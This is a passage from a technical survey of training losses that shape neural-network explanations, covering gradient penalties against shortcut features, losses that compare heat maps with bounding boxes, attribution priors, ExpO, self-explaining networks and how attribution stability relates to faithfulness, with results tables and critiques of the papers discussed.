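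The explanation loss is zero when p = 0.5, because it contains the factor 1 − 2p. This happens at the input (1, −1), where the two features cancel, even though a small change in feature 2 would alter the probability most there. The penalty can therefore reduce w₂ only through other examples. If the loss penalised the gradient of the probability itself, it would be close to zero for confident predictions instead. At (1, 1), for example, that gradient is only 0.035. Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice.

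Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, since nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Choosing λ, the weight of the explanation loss, is difficult. Developers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data, but these data often contain the same misleading patterns as the training data. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the explanation loss and the cross-entropy are roughly equal. In their test, an error of a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger λ reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

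### Experiments with planted shortcuts

To test the method, Ross and colleagues added misleading features to familiar data sets. In Decoy MNIST, each handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. Their network reached 96% test accuracy on the original digits but 55% on the decoy version. When the mask marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the original level.

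The second data set, Iris-Cancer, combined 30 measurements of tumours with four measurements of flowers that also predicted the class. Without the penalty, the network's average accuracy was 92% with the flower measurements and 81% when the researchers removed them from the test set. Training with the penalty made accuracy almost the same in both cases.

A third experiment shows more directly that the penalty can change which rule a network learns. In a set of tiny colour images, two rules predicted the class equally well, one based on the four corners and the other on three pixels in the top row. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time, but penalising the corners made it switch to the other rule. This took annotations for about 1,000 examples (5% of the data), or just 50 when every batch included annotated examples. At intermediate settings, the network used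 a mixture of both rules.

Annotations can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. When the mask marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. These are favourable cases, because the researchers knew exactly where the shortcuts were. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that masks are harder to specify when single features, such as pixels, mean little to people.

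### Integrated Gradients and contextual decomposition

A gradient penalty is zero where a function is flat, as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is at x = 2. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 still gives x an attribution of 1 at that point, and a loss can penalise this attribution.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, used Integrated Gradients. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, so they added up the attributions of those numbers to get one value per word. They supplied prior knowledge as lists of toxic terms and of identity terms, which name groups of people. Such lists take little work to make because a developer judges each word once instead of marking every text. However, a word can be irrelevant in one sentence and important in another, which Ross and colleagues give as a reason to annotate individual examples.

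In *Interpretations are useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) penalised a different explanation, contextual decomposition. It splits each hidden unit's activation into two parts, one from a chosen group of features and a remainder. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals 2 at the input (3, 1). If x₁ is the chosen group, its part is ReLU(3) = 3 and the remainder is 2 − 3 = −1. The next layer receives both parts and splits its own activations in the same way. This calculation runs forwards without derivatives, so training needs only first derivatives. The loss can also penalise an interaction between features. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (2021) adds that a program can create the annotations by applying a rule, so people don't have to mark each example.

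Rieger and colleagues ran a skin-lesion experiment on photographs from ISIC, a public collection for training cancer detectors. About half of the benign images contain brightly coloured patches, so a network can treat a patch as a sign that the lesion is harmless. They showed that ordinary networks relied on the patches and generalised poorly as a result. The annotations mark the patches as irrelevant, and the loss penalises attribution to them.

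### Can such unreliable explanations guide training?

A serious objection to all these losses is that attributions are too unstable to optimise. A change too small for a person to notice can drastically alter an image's input gradients without changing the prediction. A network could therefore have small gradients for the forbidden features at every training example but large ones at nearby inputs.

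Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, accept this criticism of the ordinary gradient penalty and respond by penalising the worst case in a neighbourhood. Their method, R4, uses the loss

explanation loss = maximum of ‖ m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ) ‖ over all shifts ξ smaller than ε

The mask m selects the forbidden features, so only those features are shifted and only their gradients are penalised. In the logistic example, the penalised gradient was zero at (1, −1). Shifting feature 2 by 0.5 raises p to 0.73 and the size of the gradient to 0.92, so the penalty is no longer zero for this input.

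This loss also limits how much the forbidden features can change the model's output. If the gradient for these features stays below δ throughout a region, moving them within that region changes the output by at most δ times the distance moved. A small gradient at a single point does not guarantee this.

Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for large networks, so Ghitu and colleagues tested three approximations. Rand-R4 tries random shifts and Adv-R4 follows gradients to search for a bad one, but both can miss the worst case. Cert-R4 calculates bounds layer by layer, much as *Verified SHAP* does, and penalises an upper limit on the gradient. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of test examples where it did worst. A group might be a particular combination of class and shortcut. In the plant data, the shortcut is the background of microscope images of leaves.

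| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Penalty on gradients averaged over noise | 85.3% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
| Best earlier robust method | 88.1% | 70.9% | 76.0% |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

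Even the ordinary gradient penalty helped on all three data sets, so it is useful despite the objection. On skin lesions, however, it lowered the average accuracy across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. That network's gradients had become stable in both the lesion and the patches, which suggests that it had learned little from either. Rand-R4 raised the worst-group accuracy to 78.2% and the average to 87.3%. Some of these results vary a lot between runs. Rand-R4's standard deviation on the plant data was 29 percentage points, so its ranking there is unreliable.

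Averaging the gradients over random noise makes an explanation more stable, but it hardly improved the results. The gain seems to come from changing the network so that its gradients stay small near the input. This fits the argument in *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) that the usual stability tests largely leave out differences in the model's outputs and can lead researchers to blame the attribution method for a weakness of the network. An input gradient gives the network's slope correctly at each point, so if the gradient changes abruptly, the network itself is irregular there, and training can correct that.

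Ghitu and colleagues found the same pattern in text. They added "spielberg" to the start of every positive film review in the training set and "jonah" to every negative one, then inserted one of the two words at random in the test reviews. Without a penalty, a fine-tuned language model had a worst-group accuracy of 0.1%. The gradient penalty raised it to 64.7%, and Adv-R4 raised it to 83.0%.

The robust reply applies mainly to gradients. It would not justify a loss based on an explanation that barely depends on the later layers, such as one produced by the positive-only rules of layer-wise relevance propagation, because that loss could do little to correct a fault in those layers.

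### How to compare a heat map with a box

Outlining every object in a photograph precisely takes much more work than drawing a rectangle around it. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) therefore tested explanation losses with bounding boxes in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, using PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two standard collections of photographs in which one image can contain several kinds of object. To save computation, each training step compared the explanation for only one randomly chosen class per image with that class's boxes.

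They compared four losses:

- **L1** measures the difference between the map and the box, so it pushes the attribution to fill the box evenly.
- **Per-pixel cross-entropy** rewards high attribution everywhere inside the box and ignores attribution outside it.
- **RRR\*** extends the idea of Ross and colleagues to any attribution method and penalises squared attribution outside the box.
- **Energy** rewards a high share of the positive attribution falling inside the box, wherever in the box it falls.

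A four-cell image shows how the losses differ. The box covers the first two cells, but the object occupies only the first. Lower losses are better, and the lowest possible Energy loss is −1.

| Attribution inside the box | Attribution outside | L1 | Cross-entropy | RRR* | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1 (mostly on the object) | 0, 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 | −1 |
| 4, 4 (fills the box) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
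| 4, 4 (spills out of the box) | 4, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.67 |

L1 and cross-entropy are both lower for the second map than for the first, even though half of the second map's attribution is on the background. Cross-entropy does not penalise the spill in the third map.

The experimental results were consistent with this analysis. The Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification performance and the share of attribution inside the boxes, while L1 gave the best overlap between the highlighted area and the box. On some images, which also had exact object outlines, the researchers found that the Energy loss put more of the attribution within the boxes on the object than L1 did. Cross-entropy had little visible effect on the maps.

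The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of loss. When the researchers applied the loss at the input, a standard ResNet-50, explained by gradients multiplied by pixel values, placed at most 55.8% of its attribution inside the boxes. An X-DNN, a variant that yields exact Integrated Gradients in one backward pass, reached 62.3%. A B-cos network reached 71.7% and also classified the images better. For each image, a B-cos network is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a single set of weights that depends on the image, so the products are a built-in explanation.

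### Choosing the layer

Rao and colleagues also applied the losses at deeper layers. They treated the activations there as the input, computed their attributions and enlarged the resulting map to image size. Localisation improved for all three types of model when the losses were applied at the final convolutional layer. With losses at the input, it improved less consistently for the standard network and the X-DNN, probably because their pixel-level maps are noisy and hard to optimise.

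Each cell in a deep layer combines information from a large area of the image. A cell inside the box can therefore carry information from outside it, and a loss at that layer would not penalise this. In the B-cos results, however, applying the loss at a middle layer improved the input-level maps about as much as applying it at the input, and training was 1.7 times as fast.

The choice of layer had a larger effect on shifted data, where test examples differ systematically from training examples. In Waterbirds-100, all training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on either background. Rao and colleagues provided boxes for 1% of the training images and averaged the results over four runs. The table gives the accuracy for waterbirds on land with the Energy loss.

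| Model | No explanation loss | Loss at the input | Loss at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | 43.4% | 56.1% | 53.1% |
| X-DNN | 38.6% | 49.2% | 54.2% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 53.7% | 47.9% | 60.7% |

The loss helped the standard network when applied at the final layer but hurt it when applied at the input. With the final-layer loss, the network's accuracy for landbirds on water also rose from 39.6% to 56.1%, and its overall accuracy from 70.8% to 78.1%.

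The researchers then used the same boxes for the reverse task, in which the network had to classify the background and the permitted region was the area outside the box. Applying the loss at the input raised the B-cos network's accuracy for waterbirds on land from 56.6% to 62.8%.

These gains leave much of the problem unsolved. The best result in the table is 60.7%, while random guessing would get half of the answers right. The paper calls waterbirds on land the worst group, but the B-cos network with the input loss did even worse on landbirds on water. Its accuracy there rose from 37.2% to 40.4%, so it still classified most of those images by their background.

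### Scarce and inaccurate annotations

These losses can work with few annotations. Training with bounding boxes for only 25 images, 1% of the PASCAL VOC training set, raised the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. Boxes for 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes for all of them. Ghitu and colleagues found that R4 could suppress shortcuts with masks for 20% of the training examples, while the ordinary gradient penalty quickly became less effective as masks became scarcer.

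The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of inaccurate annotations. Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50% during training, which had almost no effect on the Energy loss but clearly harmed the L1 loss. Ghitu and colleagues found that enlarging their masks was the most harmful of the four errors they tested, while shrinking the masks did little damage.

The results are consistent because a box marks the area the model may use, while a mask in R4 marks the area it may not. Enlarging a box lets the model use some extra background, but enlarging a mask can stop it from using the real evidence. In both cases, allowing too much does less harm than forbidding too much. An annotator who is unsure where an object ends should therefore include the doubtful area in the permitted region and use a loss that does not force the explanation to fill that region.

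Misplaced masks also reduced R4's accuracy, and Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the quality of masks matters more than their number. Even accurate masks cover only the shortcuts that someone has noticed. If the data contain several shortcuts, suppressing one can make the model rely more on another.

### Chest X-rays with rough boxes

Annotating medical images requires experts, and the boxes they draw often contain a lot of healthy tissue. In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained 224 networks to compare forms and weights of the explanation loss. Each network detected one of seven conditions in chest X-rays. The loss was the fraction of the Grad-CAM map's most highlighted half that fell outside the radiologists' boxes.

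Grad-CAM computes its maps from the gradients of a score. The researchers tried the raw score of the disease class, the difference between the two classes' raw scores, and the difference between their probabilities. They also tried the absolute values and squares of both differences. The disease score gave poor maps. Differences between raw scores gave better localisation than differences between probabilities, and the squared version was the most consistent. The researchers suggest that gradients are weak when probabilities are near 0 or 1, and that squaring discourages diffuse maps more strongly.

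This explanation is doubtful because every map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For a given image, squaring the difference or converting it to probabilities multiplies all the gradients by the same number, and rescaling cancels that number. For correctly classified images, all six versions of the difference should therefore produce the same map and the same loss. The measured differences could come from misclassified images, limited numerical precision or chance.

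The effect of the weight λ is also hard to interpret. As λ rose from 0.25 to 1, a larger share of the total attribution fell inside the boxes, but the maps highlighted fewer of the boxes. A smaller share of the most highlighted half fell inside the boxes, even though the loss penalises the part that falls outside. This may be partly because the formula in the paper counts highlighted cells. The derivative of such a count is zero almost everywhere, so the training code presumably used a slightly different loss.

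The follow-up study, *Learning from the Right Regions*, avoids this problem by using the values of the highlighted cells. It covers 14 abnormalities at once and compares the map for each one only with that abnormality's boxes. Otherwise, the loss could reward the network for explaining an enlarged heart with a region marked for fluid in the lungs. The table shows the average share of attribution inside the correct boxes.

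| Network | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1 (convolutional) | 14.0% | 55.3% | 62.5% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 5.2% | 43.3% | 55.1% |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | 6.0% | 42.2% | 40.3% |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 9.5% | 44.6% | 57.0% |

Most of the improvement came at the smallest weight, and the transformers improved greatly even without second derivatives. Guidance helped least where a box was much smaller than one cell of the heat map. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so small differences between weights may be noise. They used Grad-CAM to train and evaluate the networks, and they caution that better alignment with the boxes does not show that the explanations are faithful. Neither study tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals, where relying less on shortcuts should matter most.

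### Replacing the annotator with an average image

In *Batch-CAM*, Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli (2025) compare Grad-CAM maps with a target that needs no human annotation: the pixel-by-pixel average of all the images in a class. One version of the loss compares each image's map with its class average. The other averages the activations and gradients of all the images of a class in the batch, computes one map from these averages, and compares that map with the target. They tested both versions on handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and report more coherent maps than ordinary training produced.

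Both data sets suit this method because the objects are centred and have similar outlines. An average of ordinary dog photographs would be a blur. Averaging also preserves any shortcut that appears regularly in the training images. In Decoy MNIST, the average would contain faint grey squares in the corners, and the loss could not distinguish them from relevant features.

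## Training losses that shape explanations without annotations

Some explanation losses need neither annotations nor an average image. The developer only states a general preference, such as for few important features or for explanations that hardly change between similar inputs. Wang and colleagues distinguish two aims for such losses. One is to make the model use its features in a particular way, as their own penalties on ShapNet attributions do, for example by making it rely on only a few. The other is to make the model easier to explain correctly, without directly limiting which features it uses.

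### Sparse or even attributions in a ShapNet

Wang and colleagues tried two penalties on the attributions φ₁, …, φ_d in the last layer of a Deep ShapNet:

ℓ₁ penalty = |φ₁| + … + |φ_d|

ℓ∞ penalty = the largest |φᵢ|

The ℓ₁ penalty is meant to make attributions sparse, with most at zero. The ℓ∞ penalty discourages any single feature from dominating. Wang and colleagues suggest using it for security, since a model that depends heavily on one sensor is vulnerable to tampering with that sensor.

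The table compares three possible explanations of an output of 4.

| Attributions | ℓ₁ penalty | ℓ∞ penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 5, −1 | 6 | 5 |

The ℓ₁ penalty is the same for the first two rows because the absolute values of attributions with the same sign always add up to the size of the output. So the penalty does not favour sparse attributions for a fixed output. It penalises contributions that cancel and removes attributions that do too little to reduce the task loss. This fits the MNIST results, where it removed almost all negative contributions.

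Unlike a loss on input gradients, neither penalty needs second derivatives, because ShapNet attributions are ordinary activations from the forward pass.

The next table shows averages over 50 trained networks. Unevenness is the standard deviation of the absolute attributions divided by their mean.

| Data set and measure | ℓ∞ penalty | ℓ₁ penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast, unevenness | 0.768 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
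| Yeast, sparsity | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Breast Cancer, unevenness | 1.28 | undefined | 2.04 |
| Breast Cancer, sparsity | 0.429 | 0.841 | 0.209 |

The ℓ∞ penalty made attributions more even on both data sets. The ℓ₁ penalty quadrupled sparsity on Breast Cancer, but sparsity stayed close to zero on Yeast, which has only 8 features. The undefined value probably means that some explanations were all zeros, which would make the measure divide by zero. Accuracy barely changed.

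On MNIST, Wang and colleagues also applied the ℓ₁ penalty to every layer. They then set slots to zero pixel by pixel, starting with the smallest values, and measured accuracy. The networks trained with an ℓ₁ penalty lost the least accuracy, especially the one with the penalty on every layer. A slot that is zero in one layer stays zero in later layers, so early zeros save the most computation. Penalising every layer encourages these early zeros, while penalising only the last layer can leave early slots nonzero. Wang and colleagues left measuring the saving to future work.

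Another test removed pixels from the input image, starting with those that contributed most to the prediction. The network with the ℓ∞ penalty was more robust than the unpenalised one to the removal of its top 50 or so pixels, as expected if it relied on more of the image.

### Attribution priors

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) call such preferences attribution priors in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. They wanted to apply them to Integrated Gradients, but its many gradient calls per explanation make training very slow. They therefore developed expected gradients, which uses the training examples as baselines:

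φᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′)

The average runs over random training examples x′ and random values of α between 0 and 1. During training, a single random pair of x′ and α is enough because the noise in each attribution averages out over many steps. The method adds only one gradient call per step, although it still needs second derivatives. Developers also don't have to choose a single baseline. Expected gradients beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 synthetic benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

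Erion and colleagues tested three priors:

- **Smoothness, for images.** The penalty adds up the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels. For a row of four pixels, the attributions 1, 1, 3, 3 have a penalty of 2, while 1, 3, 1, 3 have a penalty of 6.
- **Similarity, for genes.** The penalty is the squared difference between the average absolute attributions of two genes, weighted by how closely the genes are related.
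- **Sparsity, for health records.** This prior favours a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. Average attributions of 1, 1, 1, 1 have a coefficient of 0, while 2, 2, 0, 0 have 0.5 and 4, 0, 0, 0 have 0.75.

The ℓ₁ penalty would be 4 for all three sets of attributions in the last example. The Gini coefficient differs between them, and it does not change when all the attributions shrink by the same factor. It also uses averages over many examples, so it favours the same few features for every patient. The ShapNet penalty applies to each prediction separately, so different patients can have different important features.

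The smoothness prior made networks more robust to random noise in test images, whereas applying the same penalty to plain input gradients did not. On CIFAR-10, the prior more than doubled an ordinary network's accuracy at high noise levels but lowered accuracy on clean images. When the researchers allowed a loss of only 1% in clean accuracy, the gain in robustness was modest. They also report that the gene prior reduced errors in predicting how cancer cells respond to drugs, and that the sparsity prior improved predictions of patient mortality from limited training data.

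### Making a model easier to approximate

LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model around it, but the fit can be poor. In a workshop paper, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) give the example of a man who wants to know how to improve a rejected loan application. If the lender's model has many kinks, an explanation that is right at his current income may be wrong after a small raise.

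Their solution, ExpO, trains the model so that simple explanations fit it better. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2020) describe it in full in a longer paper, also called *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*. ExpO has two versions:

fidelity loss = average over x′ near x of ( g(x′) − f(x′) )²

stability loss = average over x′ near x of ( f(x′) − f(x) )²

Here g is the linear function that best fits the model's predictions at the sampled points. The stability loss is a substitute for measuring how much the explanation itself changes between x and x′, because running an explanation method at every training step would take too long.

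Suppose the input is x = 0 and the sampled points are −1, 0 and 1. The table compares the functions 3x and |x|.

| Function | Predictions | Best line | Fidelity loss | Stability loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 3x | −3, 0, 3 | 3x | 0 | 6 |
| V shape, absolute value of x | 1, 0, 1 | constant 2/3 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The fidelity loss penalises the kink in the V but not the steepness of the straight line. The stability loss penalises the line more, even though its slope, and therefore its explanation, is the same everywhere. This loss discourages any change in the output, even one that is easy to explain. Plumb and colleagues use it for images, where single pixels mean little and an explanation only needs to identify the influential ones.

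The fidelity loss needs at least as many sampled points as there are features. With fewer, a linear function can fit every point exactly, so the loss is zero. A faster version varies one randomly chosen feature at a time.

Plumb and colleagues tested the fidelity loss on seven regression data sets, using examples the models had not seen in training. The average squared error of LIME's explanations fell on all seven. For example, it fell from 0.140 to 0.057 on housing prices and from 0.033 to 0.0025 on wine quality. Explanations from MAPLE, which learns from the data which examples count as nearby, also became more accurate. Ordinary penalties on the size of the weights had little effect, so the improvement did not come from regularisation in general.

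They also ran a user study with the housing model. Participants had to raise a predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time, and saw a new explanation after each change. The researchers hid the feature names so that participants could not use what they knew about houses. Each person worked with an ordinary model and an ExpO model side by side. After excluding 6 of the 60 participants for apparently random clicking, the researchers found the following:

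| | Ordinary model | ExpO model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of changes | 11.45 | 8.00 | |
| Found its explanations more useful | 11 people | 28 people | 15 people |
| Found its predictions closer to what they expected | 11 people | 26 people | 17 people |

Some participants preferred the ordinary model because its predictions sometimes jumped into the target range by luck. The study is good evidence that the loss helps people predict how a model will respond to small changes, but it did not test whether they could spot a model that relied on the wrong features.

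### Self-explaining networks

A self-explaining neural network computes its own explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced this design in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. In its simplest form, the prediction looks like that of a linear model, except that a neural network computes a new set of coefficients for every input:

f(x) = θ₁(x)x₁ + … + θ_d(x)x_d

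The coefficients θ(x) are the explanation, but this form alone does not guarantee that they show how the prediction changes with x. For example, the function x² fits the form if θ(x) = x. At x = 3, the prediction is 9 and the coefficient is 3, which suggests that raising x by 0.1 would add 0.3 to the prediction. The actual increase is 0.61, because the slope at that point is 6.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a loss that compares the coefficients with the true gradient:

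explanation loss = ‖ ∇f(x) − θ(x) ‖

In the example, the loss is 6 − 3 = 3. The loss is zero around an input if the coefficients stay constant there, so training favours models that are approximately linear in each neighbourhood, with coefficients that can differ between neighbourhoods.

For images, the network can replace the pixels with a small set of learned concepts. An additional loss trains it to reconstruct the image from these concepts, so that they retain the relevant information. Users see each concept as a set of training images that activate it strongly. In a network for handwritten digits, one concept seemed to represent diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s.

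Plumb and colleagues compared this design with ExpO on breast cancer data, increasing the weight of the ExpO loss until both models had about the same accuracy. LIME's error was then 0.0035 for the ExpO model and 0.013 for the self-explaining network. A self-explaining network does not need LIME, though, because it produces its own explanations. These had an error of 0.00003, about 100 times smaller than LIME's on the ExpO model, but they were about 90 times less stable by Plumb and colleagues' measure.

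### Training on insertion and deletion scores

ExpO judges an explanation by how well it predicts the effect of small changes to the input. Insertion and deletion scores instead test how well it ranks the features by importance. For insertion, the evaluator starts with a blank image, adds pixels from most to least important, and averages the probability of the target class over the steps. For deletion, the evaluator starts with the original image, removes pixels in the same order, and averages the same probability. A faithful explanation should have a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

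Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024) turned these scores into losses in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*. The original scores have no useful derivative, because each pixel is either present or absent and a tiny change in its attribution usually makes no difference. The researchers therefore blend each pixel with a background value:

share of pixel kept = 1 / (1 + e^−T(φ − t))

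Here φ is the pixel's attribution, t is the cut-off and T controls how sharp the cut-off is. If T = 1 and t = 2, pixels with attributions of 4, 3 and 1 keep 88%, 73% and 27% of their original values. A small change in an attribution now makes a small change in the image, so training can use gradient descent.

Yoshikawa and Iwata used these losses to fine-tune image classifiers they had trained. They compared the Grad-CAM explanations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images before and after fine-tuning.

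| Fine-tuning method | Both scores improved | Both scores worsened |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion losses | 57.8% | 6.9% |
| ExpO, stability loss | 41.9% | 6.7% |
| ExpO, fidelity loss | 38.7% | 7.7% |
| No explanation loss | 34.6% | 11.1% |

Better scores do not necessarily mean better explanations. The insertion loss also trains the network to recognise partly blank images, much as ViaSHAP trains on masked inputs. If the network becomes more confident when given only half the pixels, the insertion score rises even if the ranking of the pixels stays the same. Yoshikawa and Iwata point out that their losses have effects similar to training on randomly masked images, but they did not compare the two.

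A measure that the losses do not optimise directly provides more convincing evidence. The researchers removed random patches from images and checked whether the patches' total attribution correlated with the drop in the network's confidence. Their method improved this correlation on both image data sets, while the ExpO losses did not.

### Aligning attention across exits

An early-exit network can stop at an intermediate layer if it is already confident, which saves computation on easy inputs. But the early exits may focus on different parts of the image from the final one. Zhao (2026) addresses this in *Attention Consistency Regularization for Interpretable Early-Exit Neural Networks* with a loss that compares layers. The network has five exits, each with a map of attention weights over the image. The loss is

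explanation loss = average over the four early exits of ( 1 − cosine similarity with the final exit's map )

The ShapNet penalty applies to every layer separately and makes each layer's attributions sparse. Zhao's loss instead requires the layers' maps to agree with each other, without constraining what they look like.

Zhao tested weights from 0.1 to 0.5 for the loss on a data set with nine classes and 1,363 training images. Without the loss, the average similarity to the final map was 0.693. It rose to 0.821 at a weight of 0.3, an improvement of 18.5%. Similarity rose most at the fourth exit, from 0.482 to 0.828. Zhao's abstract reports this improvement alongside unchanged accuracy and a 1.97-fold speedup, but the three results come from different weights. Accuracy was unchanged at a weight of 0.4, and Zhao measured the speedup at 0.5, where similarity was only 0.768.

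Cosine similarity can also overstate the agreement between maps, because attention weights are usually positive. Two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.75. The formula allows the final map to move towards the early ones, and five uniform maps would agree perfectly without highlighting any region. Zhao did not test whether the highlighted regions affected the predictions, so the results show that the maps became more consistent but don't establish that they became more faithful.

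### Stability through lower curvature

Input gradients are unstable because they change quickly where a function curves sharply. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) compared ways to prevent this.

The explicit method adds the squared size of the input gradient to the training loss. It needs second derivatives, and training took about four times as long. The implicit method leaves the loss unchanged and uses a larger learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step.

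A larger learning rate favours flatter solutions because training cannot settle in a narrow valley if its steps are too long. If the loss near its minimum is ½hθ² for a single parameter θ, where h is the curvature, a step with learning rate η changes θ to (1 − ηh)θ. When h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up further away. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below 20 at a learning rate of 0.1, or below 4 at a learning rate of 0.5.

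This limits the curvature with respect to the parameters, while stable explanations require low curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that low parameter curvature leads to low input curvature under several idealised assumptions, including that training is close to convergence. They tested the prediction on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. Their sensitivity score, which ranges from 0 to about 2, measures how far a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can alter the direction of its attribution.

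| Training method | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Larger learning rate | 0.10 | 0.07 |

A larger learning rate therefore worked about as well as the explicit penalty, with almost no extra computation. The result needs confirmation on larger data sets and on pretrained models, since the researchers trained all their networks from scratch.

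The benefit often did not extend to explanations that use a transformer's attention weights. These weights sum to 1, so they can change much more when attention can concentrate on a single token than when it must stay nearly even. Larger learning rates allowed attention to become more concentrated and therefore less stable. Removing the requirement that the weights sum to 1 solved this for some activation functions, but it prevents developers from reusing pretrained weights.

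Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to mislead it, also produces sparse gradient maps without an explanation loss. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical reason. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.1. If a linear model has weights (3, 4), the attacker can change its output by up to 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. With weights (5, 0), which have the same Euclidean length, the maximum change is 0.5. Resisting the attack therefore favours weights concentrated on fewer pixels.

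The worst-case change in a linear model's output is proportional to the ℓ₁ norm of its weights, so adversarial training acts like an ℓ₁ penalty on the input gradients. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer, in the limit of unlimited data, unlimited width and very small attacks. The objective in their proof closely resembles adversarial training but is not always identical to it.

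### Whether smoother or sparser maps are more faithful

The main objection to these losses is that a map can become smoother or sparser without becoming more faithful. In the extreme case, a model that always outputs zero would score perfectly on both ShapNet penalties, the smoothness prior and both ExpO losses, and only the task loss prevents this outcome.

When Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a trained ResNet-50 with a smoother function, sensitivity fell to 0.00, the best score of any method, but accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. A stability score therefore means little unless the model also predicts well.

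Even for an accurate model, stability and faithfulness can conflict. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that making an explanation less sensitive can make it less faithful, and that in the extreme the explanation becomes a constant. However, *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, averaging an explanation over nearby inputs improves both stability and faithfulness.

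These results are compatible because faithfulness depends on the size of the changes that an explanation should predict. At x = 0.1, the function |x| has a slope of 1. Smoothing replaces this with the average slope over all points within a distance of 1, which is only 0.1 because the positive and negative slopes nearly cancel. This makes predictions worse for steps of 0.05, where the original slope is exact. For steps of 1 in either direction, however, the average slope has half the mean squared error (0.81 instead of 1.62).

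Averaging a finished map hides the model's kink without removing it. ExpO and the curvature methods try to remove the kink during training, so a smooth map can then accurately describe a smoother model. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* reports that adversarial training made gradient explanations both less sensitive and more faithful.

In Yoshikawa and Iwata's experiments, ExpO's losses did not improve average insertion and deletion scores, although they were designed to make explanations more stable and accurate. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ExpO because the researchers had to adapt it to images, and its fidelity loss was meant for tabular data with meaningful features. Still, it shows that a method can improve one measure of explanation quality without improving another. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) concludes that the right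 balance between faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and simplicity depends on the task. For the loan applicant, an explanation's accuracy over realistic changes in income matters more than its smoothness.

Sparse attributions are also harder to interpret in Deep ShapNets, whose explanations can assign zero to a feature that affects the prediction. An ℓ₁ penalty could make the model ignore more features, or it could move their influence into other features' attributions. Wang and colleagues did not report how far the penalised networks' attributions were from the exact Shapley values, so the sparsity of 0.841 on Breast Cancer could reflect either effect. A Shallow ShapNet would not have this ambiguity, because its attributions are exact.

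## The cost in accuracy and computation

A post-hoc method leaves the model unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy. However, it takes extra computing time and, when the method is approximate, introduces error into the explanations. Building the explanation into the model can reduce both the computing time and the error, but it either restricts the functions the network can learn or adds a second objective to training. Either change can make the predictions worse.

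Comparing an interpretable model with an unrestricted network of similar size shows how its design affects accuracy. Comparing it with the best available model shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing it. ShapNets do well in the first comparison, but on photographs they do very badly in the second.

### ShapNets and ordinary networks

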